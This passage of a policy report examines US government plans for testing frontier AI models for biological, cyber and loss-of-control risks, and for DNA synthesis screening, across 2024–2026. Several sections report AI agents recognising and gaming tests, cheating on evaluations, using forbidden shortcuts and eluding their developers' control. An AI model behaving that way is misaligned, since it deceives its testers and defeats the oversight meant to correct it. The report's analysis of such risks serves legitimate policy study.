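The joint roadmap was due on May 22, 2025, and the Energy Department's pilot on July 21, two days before the Action Plan came out. The agencies had to share the roadmap only with the national security adviser, and section 3.3(g) did not require them to announce the pilot. They could have met either deadline without the public knowing, so it remains unclear whether they did.

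In May 2026 NIST announced that CAISI's agreements with developers support testing in classified environments, which the pilot was meant to make possible. NIST did not name the facilities or say whether the classified testing covers biology or chemistry. The announcement is consistent with a working Energy Department pilot, but equally consistent with cyber testing at the NSA's facilities.

The published record on unclassified tests is more complete for 2024, when AISI's two reports both covered biology, than for later years. NIST's May 2026 announcement included no biological results and did not break down CAISI's evaluations by subject. Scale's DualChem benchmark covers chemistry, but it does not show how models performed in the government's own tests.

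More informative results on recent models come from outside the government. In April 2026, SecureBio spent a week testing two unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the filter for biological content switched off. The model outscored every human expert on written tests of expert knowledge in biology and biosecurity. It also did well on multi-step tasks, though SecureBio considered those results less conclusive. It is no longer new for a leading model to outscore experts on written tests, so testers learn more by examining what the model can do in practice and the safeguards against malicious use.

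### Checking the safeguards as well as the model

By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all released models with extra protection against biological misuse, because they could no longer rule out that the models would help someone make a weapon. Developers may remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, and add separate filters that check the model's inputs and outputs. Some also restrict the most capable versions to vetted users and monitor for misuse after release.

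Government testers now have both a model's abilities and its safeguards to measure. They can measure abilities using the versions without safeguards that developers give CAISI, and use the version that the public will get to check whether the safeguards work. In NSM-25, the White House asked AISI for guidance on testing safeguards, but the minimum set of pre-release tests covered only dangerous abilities.

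The safeguards of leading models differ considerably. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts, while the best models on the same test refused more than 90%. GPT-5.6 Sol also answered 99% of the safe prompts correctly, which matters because a model that refused every question about viruses would be useless to a vaccine researcher. SecureBio tested a likely launch version, so the figures may not exactly match those for the released model.

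Refusal tests are less useful when the developer means to give some people dangerous knowledge. In May 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, and committed to keeping it from the general public. According to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, the company planned to sponsor its use by vetted biodefence organisations and by the American and allied governments. Testers of such a model would need to check how well the company vets its users, since scientific expertise does not guarantee good intentions. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, as reported in CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*.

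Specialised biological models have received less of this attention. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite an Epoch AI review of about 370 models trained for biology, which found that fewer than 3% of the accompanying publications documented any safeguards. Many of these models are far smaller than a frontier chatbot, so a rule based on general ability or computing power could miss them. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* recommends that CAISI test the most advanced biological design tools, including non-commercial ones, with help from the interagency TRAINS Taskforce.

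### Shared or single leadership

A serious biological test needs people who understand the model, the laboratory work and the likely attackers, and no agency has all three. If one agency runs everything, it may favour the tests it already knows how to do. Commerce, for example, is good at measurement and might keep improving its question sets while neglecting the harder problem of practical skill. NSM-25 also required the other agencies to contribute (Homeland Security "shall provide" its expertise), whereas under the Action Plan an overstretched agency could turn CAISI down.

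Sharing the work may also protect it from cuts to any one participant. In The Hill's *The US can’t afford to dismantle DHS’s Weapons of Mass Destruction Office*, the office's head from 2023 to 2025 called it the federal office best equipped to prevent a chemical attack by drone. A former head is not a neutral judge, but losing an office with that expertise does real harm. However, NSM-25 did not require any agency to take over if Homeland Security's contribution faltered.

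The main argument for a single lead agency is accountability. If the roadmap never appeared, Energy, Homeland Security and AISI could each blame the other two. With CAISI in charge, Congress knows whom to question, and a company doesn't have to negotiate with several agencies over the same model. A lead agency can also borrow the expertise it lacks, as CAISI does through TRAINS. Biden used this arrangement for nuclear risk, with the Energy Department in the lead.

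Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, who was Biden's homeland security adviser when he signed NSM-25, and her colleagues now favour a single lead. They want Congress to let CAISI write binding rules on biological risk, audit developers' tests and fine companies that do not comply. CAISI would have to consult HHS, the Energy Department's laboratories and the Defense Department, and would host a "fusion cell" where experts from these agencies and the intelligence community work together in one place. The proposal does not include Homeland Security in either group.

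Their proposal seems better than both of the arrangements tried so far because it combines one responsible agency with named helpers. The Action Plan makes CAISI responsible but names no helpers. It sets no deadline or minimum number of tests and requires no report, so it would be hard to show that CAISI had failed. CAISI also has little money for the job, and CSIS warned that the administration's proposed budget cuts threatened both NIST and CAISI.

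The same centre led the unclassified work under both documents, so the number of tests since 2025 does not settle the argument. The two arrangements differ most on classified tests, for which there is the least public evidence.

NSM-25 required AISI to send any dangerous finding to the model's developer, along with any recommended fixes. Neither the memorandum nor the AI Action Plan specifies what the government should do if the developer does not act on such a warning. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) argues that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that the country needs clear triggers for action before a crisis. The closest existing example is the classified threshold in Trump's June 2026 order, but it covers only cyber abilities. A model with more knowledge of biology than any expert would not count as a covered frontier model unless its hacking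 abilities also met the threshold.

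## Screening DNA orders and overseeing biological research

Testing AI models does not address someone who develops a biological weapon with an untested model or no model at all. A harmful sequence designed on a computer cannot infect anyone until somebody turns it into physical DNA or RNA, which laboratories often buy from commercial suppliers. A supplier that checks its orders can stop a dangerous one without knowing what software produced the design. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describe the step from digital sequence to physical material as the key chokepoint for intercepting misuse.

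In NSM-25, Biden asked agencies for better screening tools and voluntary norms. The Action Plan was stricter, recommending that screening be a condition of federal research money. The binding rules, however, came from a 2024 framework, a May 2025 executive order, and a policy the White House issued in November 2026, 15 months late.

### How screening works

Screening software compares an order with "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA or RNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The supplier also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to buy. If either check raises doubts, staff review the order and may question the customer, refuse the sale or tell the authorities.

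Suppliers began screening DNA orders voluntarily. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces concern about synthetic DNA to 2002, when scientists in New York showed that they could produce working poliovirus from synthetic material alone. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to order a tiny fragment of the smallpox genome for delivery to a London house. Later that year a federal advisory board recommended that the government tie research funding to the use of suppliers that screened, which the government did more than 17 years later.

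Human review makes screening DNA orders expensive. In 2009, two of the largest manufacturers proposed replacing it with an automated comparison against a preselected list of worrying sequences, which they would keep updating. Critics objected that this would catch less than many companies' existing methods, and the two firms withdrew the proposal within months. Cost is still a problem because synthetic DNA has become cheaper while experts' time has not.

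Progress in AI could also weaken screening. Mehta and Hopkins warn that AI tools make it easier to design sequences that evade checks based on lists of known threats. Providers can still screen orders for physical DNA whatever model the customer used, but their screening software has to improve as the models do.

### Tools and voluntary norms in NSM-25

Section 3.3(g)(ii) of the memorandum gave Defense, HHS, Energy, Homeland Security and the National Science Foundation (NSF) until June 21, 2025 to support the use of AI and powerful computers for biosafety and biosecurity. The same duty applied to any other agency developing AI systems trained largely on biological and chemical data. The White House listed five kinds of work:

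- tools for screening biological and chemical research done on computers
- algorithms for screening DNA and RNA orders
- highly reliable software for new biotechnologies
- screening of complete orders or data streams from cloud laboratories and biofoundries
- ways of reducing the risks, such as medical countermeasures.

A cloud laboratory runs automated experiments for remote customers, and a biofoundry automates the engineering of organisms. Both could matter as much as DNA suppliers, because customers who lack hands-on skill can pay for automated lab work instead. Screening the complete order might also reveal a purpose that isn't clear from any single request.

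The list was ambitious, but agencies had only a weak duty to act on it. They had to "support efforts" in these areas "as appropriate", none of them was in charge, and suppliers and cloud laboratories did not have to use anything the agencies built.

Section 3.3(g)(iv) gave NSF until April 22, 2025, to seek to convene universities and scientific publishers to write voluntary standards for releasing computational models, data sets and methods that others could misuse. Publishers can help, but they control only some of the ways scientists share their work. A scientist whose journal held back a risky model could still post it elsewhere.

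The task with the longest deadline, in section 3.3(g)(v), was to produce guidance on the benefits and risks of *in silico* research, meaning research done on a computer. OSTP, the National Security Council staff and the White House's pandemic office had until April 17, 2026, and were to draw on the 2024 federal policy for overseeing experiments that could make pathogens more dangerous. In May 2025, Trump gave OSTP 120 days to revise or replace that policy, so the guidance would have been based on rules that were about to change.

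None of these three tasks appears to have produced a public result. That is weak evidence that agencies didn't build the screening tools, since they could have done so without announcing it. It is much stronger evidence that they didn't finish the publishing standards and the guidance, which would be useless unless scientists could read them. Trump ended all three duties when he rescinded NSM-25 in June 2026.

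### A condition of funding in the Action Plan

The AI Action Plan recommended requiring every institution with federal research funding to use DNA synthesis equipment and suppliers that have robust sequence screening and customer checks. It also called for enforcing this requirement rather than relying on suppliers' voluntary statements.

The second recommendation was for OSTP to convene government and industry to develop a way for suppliers to share data about potentially fraudulent or malicious customers. Refusing a suspicious order offers no protection if the customer can buy the same sequence from another supplier. According to Epstein and colleagues, the Harvard biologist George Church proposed a clearinghouse as early as 2004 to check for related orders placed with other companies.

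NSM-25 is firmer than the plan in most areas, but the plan is stricter on DNA orders. It sets a funding condition, so a university that doesn't comply can lose its grants, whereas the norms in NSM-25 were voluntary and carried no penalty. The plan is also narrower, with no recommendations on cloud laboratories, scientific publishing or guidance for computational research.

The comparison is a little unfair to Biden, whose administration had made screening a condition of funding six months before he signed NSM-25. That is probably why the memorandum focused on tools. Trump had ordered a stricter version of the funding requirement 11 weeks before the plan came out, so the plan's more original contribution was the data-sharing mechanism.

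### The 2024 framework and its late replacement

OSTP released the first funding condition on April 29, 2024, as Biden had directed in his 2023 executive order on AI. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) presents the condition as a way to manage the risks of AI while benefiting from synthetic biology. *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the preparedness office at HHS, confirms that the requirements were a condition of federal money for life sciences research.

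The buying rule, due to start on April 26, 2025, would limit funded researchers to suppliers that attested to following the framework. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Customers* (2024) advised buyers that they could check a supplier's website for this statement. The Department of Energy's *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Framework* (2024) set similar terms for the department's grants and made recipients pass the requirement on to any institution they shared the money with. Checking for a statement took little effort, but buyers could not tell from it whether the supplier's screening worked.

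*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes OSTP's plan to tighten the checks in two stages. At first, suppliers had to screen sequences of at least 200 nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) against government lists of dangerous agents. From October 13, 2026, the minimum would fall to 50. Suppliers would also have to look for sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even from unlisted organisms, and for short pieces that a customer could join into something dangerous.

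The second stage never took effect. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, and Mehta and Hopkins note that this called the framework's standing into question. On May 5, nine days after the buying rule was due to start, he signed Executive Order 14292, "Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research". It gave OSTP 90 days, until August 3, to revise or replace the framework, and set a 180-day deadline, November 1, for legislative proposals covering research without federal funding. In its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the proposals as a necessary step and urged OSTP to approach Congress sooner.

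Epstein and colleagues report that the administration missed both deadlines. Meanwhile, researchers could not be sure which rules applied. Epstein and colleagues say the order countermanded the funding requirement, while *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* treats the 2024 framework as in force until OSTP revised it. The second reading fits the order better, because an instruction to replace a rule does not normally repeal it. But a university's purchasing office could reasonably have waited for the revised framework.

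### The November 2026 policy

The White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on November 5, 2026. It replaces suppliers' own assurances with outside verification. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, NIST will set standards and verify the "screeners" that compare orders with sequences of concern. HHS, with the Agriculture Department, will publish a list of approved suppliers, and recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy from those suppliers.

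Approved suppliers must send orders of 50 or more nucleotides to a verified screener, verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes further duties in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Screeners must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers must report any concerns they cannot resolve. NIST will test both screeners and suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them.

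The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. A machine must not run any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. Without this rule, a researcher could buy a machine and avoid suppliers' checks from then on.

After a violation, an institution can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's conduct can count against the whole institution. The government can also use the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding it. On paper, this fulfils the Action Plan's first recommendation. The second is less clearly met, because reports to the FBI could help investigators connect suspicious orders, but a supplier would not learn from them alone that another has just turned the same customer away.

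Biosecurity experts mostly welcomed the policy, with reservations. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*, quotes three of them. Drew Endy of Stanford University considered the move from voluntary screening to verification real progress, but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worried that someone could split an order among several suppliers into pieces too short to trigger screening. No supplier would see the whole order, which is a good argument for the data sharing the Action Plan recommended.

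Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange older machines but does not require them to. She also noted that scientists can modify DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch. She wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural outbreaks.

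The delay also means that the policy, which takes effect in phases over 340 days, will not be fully in force until October 2027. Under the 2024 framework, screening from 50 nucleotides would have begun a year earlier.

### The same order from two buyers

Suppose two people each order the same 150-nucleotide piece of a dangerous virus's genome. One works in a university laboratory with an Energy Department grant for life sciences research. The other is a private buyer in the United States with no federal funding.

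| Rule | Funded university laboratory | Unfunded private buyer |
|---|---|---|
| HHS guidance, 2023 | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| OSTP framework, first stage, April 2025 | Must use a supplier that attests to screening, but the order is too short for the required check | Does not apply |
| National policy, fully in force October 2027 | Must use an approved supplier; a verified screener checks the order | Does not apply |
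| Senate bill S. 3741, not passed | Supplier would have to screen | Supplier would have to screen |

Once the national policy is fully in force, the screener should flag and report the university's order, and the supplier will have to verify the customer. If the researcher is developing a vaccine, the supplier can fill the order and keep the record. If the researcher uses an unlisted supplier to avoid verification, the whole university risks losing its funding. A new benchtop machine would have to block the job until a verified screener authorised it.

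In December 2026 the laboratory's position is less certain. The new policy has replaced the 2024 framework, but the deadlines for buying from approved suppliers have not arrived. The Energy Department's grant terms, for example, refer to the 2024 framework by name, and it is unclear whether the department would still enforce them.

How closely a private buyer's order is screened depends on the supplier. HHS wrote its 2023 guidance for all suppliers and users, explaining in the Federal Register (2023) that benchtop machines were spreading and that all types of synthetic genetic material now needed equal care. The guidance is voluntary, but many large companies screen every customer, so an order placed with one of them may get much the same scrutiny as the university's. A buyer refused by one company can still look for another that sells only to private customers, and NTI notes that such a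 company has little reason to pay for screening.

Some laws do apply to both buyers. Nobody may possess the complete genomes of certain listed viruses without government authorisation, and making the smallpox virus without permission carries a sentence of 25 years to life. These laws give suppliers a reason to watch for the most obviously dangerous orders, but they do not require suppliers to check every customer and usually would not cover a short fragment of another virus.

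### What only Congress can add

The funding condition gives suppliers, including foreign ones, a strong commercial incentive to screen. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites an estimate that federally funded institutions make up about three quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA. A supplier that refused to screen would lose access to most of that market. But an estimated 25% of human pathogen research in the United States has no federal funding, and a lone attacker is unlikely to have any either.

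Trump acknowledged this gap in his May 2025 order by asking for legislative proposals. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, on January 29, 2026. Mehta and Hopkins call it the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector. The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills into a law that covers every supplier, with binding rules from the Commerce Department within a year and NIST tests that include AI-designed sequences.

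Unusually, much of the industry wants to be regulated. Major American synthesis companies have endorsed legislation that would cover the whole market, because those that pay for screening now compete with firms that do not. Mehta and Hopkins caution that rules could entrench large companies, which can afford compliance more easily than small ones. They suggest clear public standards from NIST and a competitive market in outside screening services, so that a small supplier would not need to build its own system. Support extends beyond the industry. In June, GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), signed by life scientists, technologists and former White House officials, called for mandatory screening and recordkeeping.

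The European Union may act before the United States. It is considering a law that would cover all businesses that sell or make synthetic DNA and RNA in the EU, with penalties of up to 5% of annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect its adoption in 2027. In the United States, neither bill had passed by early December 2026. Both will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

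## Loss of control and autonomous behaviour: who was told to test for it

Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. It can happen without anyone intending harm. In NSM-25, the 2024 national security memorandum, Biden told Commerce's testing centre to test for part of this danger. The 2025 Action Plan does not mention loss of control. Since Trump rescinded NSM-25 in June 2026, no public presidential document has required an agency to test commercial models for it.

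### What AISI had to test

NSM-25 does not use the phrase "loss of control". The closest wording is in section 3.3(c), which required Commerce's unclassified tests to cover "cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, system autonomy, and other risks as appropriate". The memorandum does not define "system autonomy". Section 3.3(e)(i) is more specific. It required AISI, in its first tests of at least two models, to assess whether the models could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" and whether they could "automate development and deployment of other models with such capabilities".

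The memorandum's wording covers less than it seems to. It plainly covers a model that a criminal tells to break into a bank and leaves to work unaided for a week. That behaviour is autonomous and malicious, but the model is doing what its operator asked. The wording only arguably covers a model that breaks into the same bank to get computing power for some harmless task. Its operator has lost control of it, but "malicious" describes its behaviour poorly.

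AISI also had to assess "capabilities", meaning what a model can do. To judge the risk of losing control, testers must also know what a model tends to do when nobody has asked for harm, and whether its operators would notice. These questions need different tests. Testers might measure ability by putting a model on an isolated network, telling it to copy itself to another machine and seeing how far it gets. To measure tendency, they might give the model an ordinary job, leave a forbidden shortcut available and see whether the model uses it. AISI could have complied with section 3.3(e)(i) by running only tests of ability.

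Other parts of the memorandum are broader. Section 7 defines "AI safety" as reducing harm from causes including accidents and the "unintended behavior of AI models". Because section 3.3(c) calls for "safety testing", one could argue that AISI had to examine unintended behaviour too. The memorandum also borrows the definition of a dual-use foundation model from Biden's 2023 order, which gives evading human control through deception as an example, so the drafters evidently knew about the problem. But these definitions set no deadlines, and the task that had a deadline was worded more narrowly.

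AISI's guidance for developers did not have to cover autonomy either. AISI was free to include it, but companies could not count on getting an official way to measure whether a model might evade its controls.

Neither of AISI's two published reports had a section on autonomous malicious behaviour. The report on OpenAI's o1 did cover AI development, which is relevant to the automation item.

### No agency for classified tests

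Section 3.3(f) of NSM-25 assigns classified tests for "cyber, nuclear, and radiological risks", and section 3.3(g) calls for planning similar tests for chemical and biological threats. Neither section mentions autonomy. Under section 3.3(c), the other agencies were to run classified tests in their "appropriate areas of expertise", but no department specialises in loss of control the way the Energy Department specialises in nuclear weapons.

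Leaving these tests unclassified is defensible. Testers do not need weapons data to find out whether a model misleads its operators, and AI developers and independent researchers probably know more about the subject than any intelligence agency. Some questions depend on secrets, such as whether a model could break out of a particular military network, but the NSA could have covered part of that in its cyber tests.

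No agency other than AISI had a duty to test for autonomous behaviour, whereas the NSA would still have had to test for cyber risk if AISI had neglected it. The classified annex may have filled this gap, but nothing in the public text suggests that it did.

### What the Action Plan leaves out

The Action Plan does not contain the words "loss of control", "autonomy", "deception" or "self-improvement". "Autonomous" appears twice, once to describe drones and once in the name of a proposed Defense Department proving ground. In the passage on frontier models, the White House warned of new national security risks "in areas such as cyberattacks" and the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive (CBRNE) weapons, "as well as novel security vulnerabilities". It recommended that CAISI lead the evaluations of frontier models for these risks with agencies that have "relevant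 expertise in CBRNE and cyber risks".

The AI Action Plan's introduction says that the country must "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI", which could easily include loss of control, but the plan doesn't assign the task to any agency. It also recommends that CAISI check adversaries' AI systems for "backdoors and other malicious behavior", but doesn't recommend the same for American models. Checking only adversaries' systems makes sense if the worry is sabotage by a foreign government, but it makes less sense if the worry is that training can go wrong, since that can happen in any country.

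The plan also says that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and that this makes the model's behaviour hard to predict. This is the closest the plan comes to describing how people might lose control of a system. But it treats the problem as an obstacle to using AI in defence and other work where lives are at stake, and mainly recommends research. It does not recommend that anyone test unpredictable models before companies release them.

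### The texts of 2026

Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 concerns commercial models before release, but the White House based its threshold only on "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that often ignored instructions to stop would fall outside the scheme if it was poor at hacking. Section 4 of the order tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting "anyone who utilizes AI" to break into computers, including people who use AI agents to do it. This section is much less useful when an agent breaks in without being told to, because the computer crime laws the order cites generally require a person to have acted knowingly.

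NSPM-11, which Trump signed three days later, is more direct about control. Section 2(c) requires the national security agencies to assure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Controllability means being able to monitor a system's operation and results and correct it as needed. Steerability means being able to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. An agency that had both could hardly lose control of its system. On the government's own use of AI, this wording is clearer than that of Biden's NSM-25, which lists nine risks from such use, including privacy harms and poor performance, but not a system that works against its operators.

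The requirement covers only systems that the government adopts, so it does not apply to a company's model that no national security agency uses. The same paragraph bars any company from being able to disable or materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects soldiers from losing a system because its supplier changes its mind. It also means that a developer who finds a dangerous fault in its model cannot switch off the military's copy without approval, so the agency has to be able to do so itself.

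The White House addressed developers' own models in September 2026, after reports of AI systems eluding their makers' control. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29. Under the accord, the companies are to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of their models (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches what the people responsible for it intend. The accord therefore comes closer to addressing loss of control in commercial models than any of Trump's earlier texts.

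The work belongs to the companies. 新京报's *加强对前沿人工智能模型的安全管控 美国多家科技企业签署协议* (2026), a Beijing newspaper's report based on Chinese state television, sets out four layers of checks:

- internal controls, including some to stop models from breaking into or accessing technical systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes problems
- an independent outside reviewer
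- an independent committee of the board, which oversees the repairs.

The accord is voluntary and lists no penalties, but it includes the statement that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

The table compares the closest wording in each text.

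| Text | Closest wording | Who checks | Which systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSM-25, 2024 | "System autonomy"; "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" | AISI | Commercial frontier models |
| Action Plan, 2025 | "Backdoors and other malicious behavior" | CAISI | Adversaries' systems |
| EO 14409, 2026 | None; cyber ability only | Nobody | None |
| NSPM-11, 2026 | "Steerable, and controllable" | National security agencies | Systems they adopt |
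| White House accord, 2026 | "Capabilities and alignment" | Developers and their outside reviewers | The developers' own models |

This record has at least three possible interpretations: no agency has the duty to test commercial models for loss of control; the Commerce centre, now called CAISI, has that duty by implication; or the administration left the duty out on purpose.

### Nobody has the duty

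The public texts support this view for the period since June 5, 2026. It is wrong for the 589 days before that, when NSM-25 formally made AISI and its successor responsible for testing autonomy. That duty ended when Trump rescinded the memorandum, because none of the later texts had repeated it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave this view some support on the day he signed the accord. He said that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion", according to Rugaber and colleagues. Amodei has called for a slowdown in AI development, so he is not neutral. But he runs one of the companies the government would test, so he would probably know if an agency was clearly in charge of the problem.

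A duty to test for loss of control could still exist in a secret or unpublished text, such as the classified annex to NSPM-11 or the August framework for early access to models. The annex seems unlikely to impose that duty on CAISI, because Trump did not address NSPM-11 to the Secretary of Commerce. The framework is more likely to contain one, because it reportedly covers "national security risks", which could easily include loss of control. However, no single office seems to be in charge of the framework's reviews.

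Trump has also created a "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, that will consult consumers, religious organisations, AI companies and others, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). He has asked his science advisory council for a report on AI's risks, ABC News reported in November. Either effort could lead to an assignment to test models, but consulting people and writing a report are not themselves testing.

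### CAISSI has it by implication

This view relies on the words "such as". The Action Plan names cyberattacks and weapons as examples of national security risks, and a model that its operators cannot stop would surely be one too. Bullock also read the list as examples when the plan came out, describing the risks as "potentially including" those from cyberattacks and weapons. MacKenzie saw the 2025 renaming as a continuation of the institute's core mission, which is a further reason to think the old subjects carried over, though neither MacKenzie nor Bullock mentioned loss of control.

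The centre's work partly supports the argument. Its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, features a research post called "Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations". An agent that cheats on a test gets its score in a way the testers did not intend, so the staff have studied at least one kind of unintended behaviour without a public instruction to.

Cyber tests also provide some evidence about loss of control. A model with no hacking skill is unlikely to break out of a well-secured network, so a low score is reassuring. But by 2026 the leading models were very good at finding security flaws. A high score on a test of how much a model helps an attacker does not show whether the model would use that skill without being asked.

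A bigger difficulty is that the centre's mission statement does not include autonomy among its examples of risks. According to NIST, CAISSI will focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", the same list that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced in June 2025. After the centre got its latest name in autumn 2026, the department changed "AI" to "SI" throughout the statement but left the list unchanged, even though the public was already worried about AI agents getting out of control. The statement mentions "covert, malicious behavior" only in adversaries' systems.

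The open wording therefore allows the centre to test for loss of control but does not require it to, so the centre could never test for autonomy and still comply with its instructions. Because it has only $10 million a year and no permanent director, it will probably start with the risks on its list.

### The omission was a choice

The wording suggests that the omission was deliberate. In NSM-25, Biden named cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and system autonomy, in that order. Lutnick's list has the first three in the same order but leaves out system autonomy, which somebody working from the older list would have had to delete. The White House also had good reason to know what NSM-25 contained, because Trump had told his national security adviser to review every such memorandum by March 2025. The official who held that post in July was one of the three who signed the Action Plan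 that month.

Officials may have removed autonomy because they thought it too speculative, as Lutnick's word "demonstrable" suggests. Dropping "safety" from the centre's name is consistent with this, though MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reported that Lutnick indicated the change would not mean abandoning safety concerns. With a small budget, removing autonomy was defensible in mid-2025, because testers could already measure whether a model helped with a cyberattack, while people still disagreed about how to test for loss of control.

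That reason has since become much weaker. In September 2026 the president himself signed an accord under which companies must stop their models from breaking into systems in unintended ways. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on a survey in which dozens of current and former officials put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10% or more. Nearly half of the respondents had served in the Defense Department. The survey shows that the worry is not confined to AI researchers, but "dozens" is not a share, so it doesn't show how common the view is in government.

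Officials may instead have decided that developers are better placed to handle the problem. Trump made this case after signing the accord, telling reporters that "it's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex (quoted by Duball). The argument has some merit, since a developer can watch a model throughout its training, while a government tester may get it for a few weeks near the end. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, called the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, but added that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

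Critics reply that developers have strong reasons to hurry. Alex Pascal, the executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before one of the 2026 incidents. The accord's outside reviewers might catch such failures, but no agency has a public duty to read their findings.

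Trump's argument also does not rule out government testing. His administration works with developers to test the same complex models for cyber and weapons risks, and it could use its agreements with those developers to test for loss of control too.

The omission in the 2025 wording seems most likely to have been deliberate, but the reason is harder to establish. The accord came 14 months after the Action Plan, so it is good evidence that the White House now prefers to leave the problem to developers, but weak evidence of the thinking behind the plan. Since June 2026, no agency has had a public duty to test for loss of control, though CAISSI may do so if it chooses.

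### When AI speeds up AI research

None of the later texts repeats the memorandum's item on automation, so no agency has a public duty to test whether a model could build other dangerous models. Automation also matters for every other kind of test. If AI speeds up research, testers have less time to examine each model before the next one arrives, and the research becomes harder for people to check as AI does more of it.

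The timing of government tests is also a problem. The tests in NSM-25 were to take place before a model's "public deployment or release", and early access under Executive Order 14409 is timed to the model's release to outsiders. A company can use a new model in its own research for months before then, so the model may already have helped to build its successor by the time government testers receive it.

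## Research on interpretability and control

Government testers can record what a model does during a test, but it is harder to know whether the model will behave the same way afterwards. Capable AI agents can learn to recognise a test and game it, according to DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a report on research problems for national security. Interpretability research, which usually studies a model's inner workings to explain why it produces a given output, could help. Control researchers look for dependable ways to direct an AI system and correct it when it goes wrong.

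Since 2024 the White House has assigned research on interpretability and control in NSM-25, the Action Plan and NSPM-11. Only the Action Plan named an agency to lead it, DARPA, which has since started a programme to carry out the recommendation. By late November 2026 DARPA had not announced any projects funded through the programme.

### Eight agencies and no lead

In section 3.3(h) of NSM-25, the White House gave eight bodies the same two research duties: the Defense, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the National Science Foundation (NSF), the NSA, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps.

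Their first duty was to "prioritize research on AI safety and trustworthiness" and to seek outside partners where appropriate. This work "may include" interpretability, along with several other subjects:

- formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check that software meets its specification
- technologies that protect privacy
- ways to reduce risks to civil liberties and human rights
- how people and AI systems interact
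- the social effects of detecting and labelling synthetic media.

The second duty was to prioritise research on the security, robustness and reliability of "AI systems and controls".

The section uses "shall" but imposes a very weak requirement. The agencies had to act only "as appropriate", the list of subjects was optional, and there was no budget or deadline. The geospatial agency could have complied by studying how its analysts react to labelled images, without funding any interpretability research. All eight agencies could have complied in similar ways. It is also hard to check whether an agency did "prioritize" the research, because the section does not identify what the research should take priority over.

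The section's breadth had some advantages. NSF funds basic research at universities, and the NSA can study systems that university researchers may not see, so the two would probably notice different problems. Elsewhere in the memorandum, Biden told NSF to keep distributing computing power and data to universities, nonprofits and independent researchers through the National AI Research Resource pilot. This matters for interpretability because studying a large model's inner workings takes a lot of computing power.

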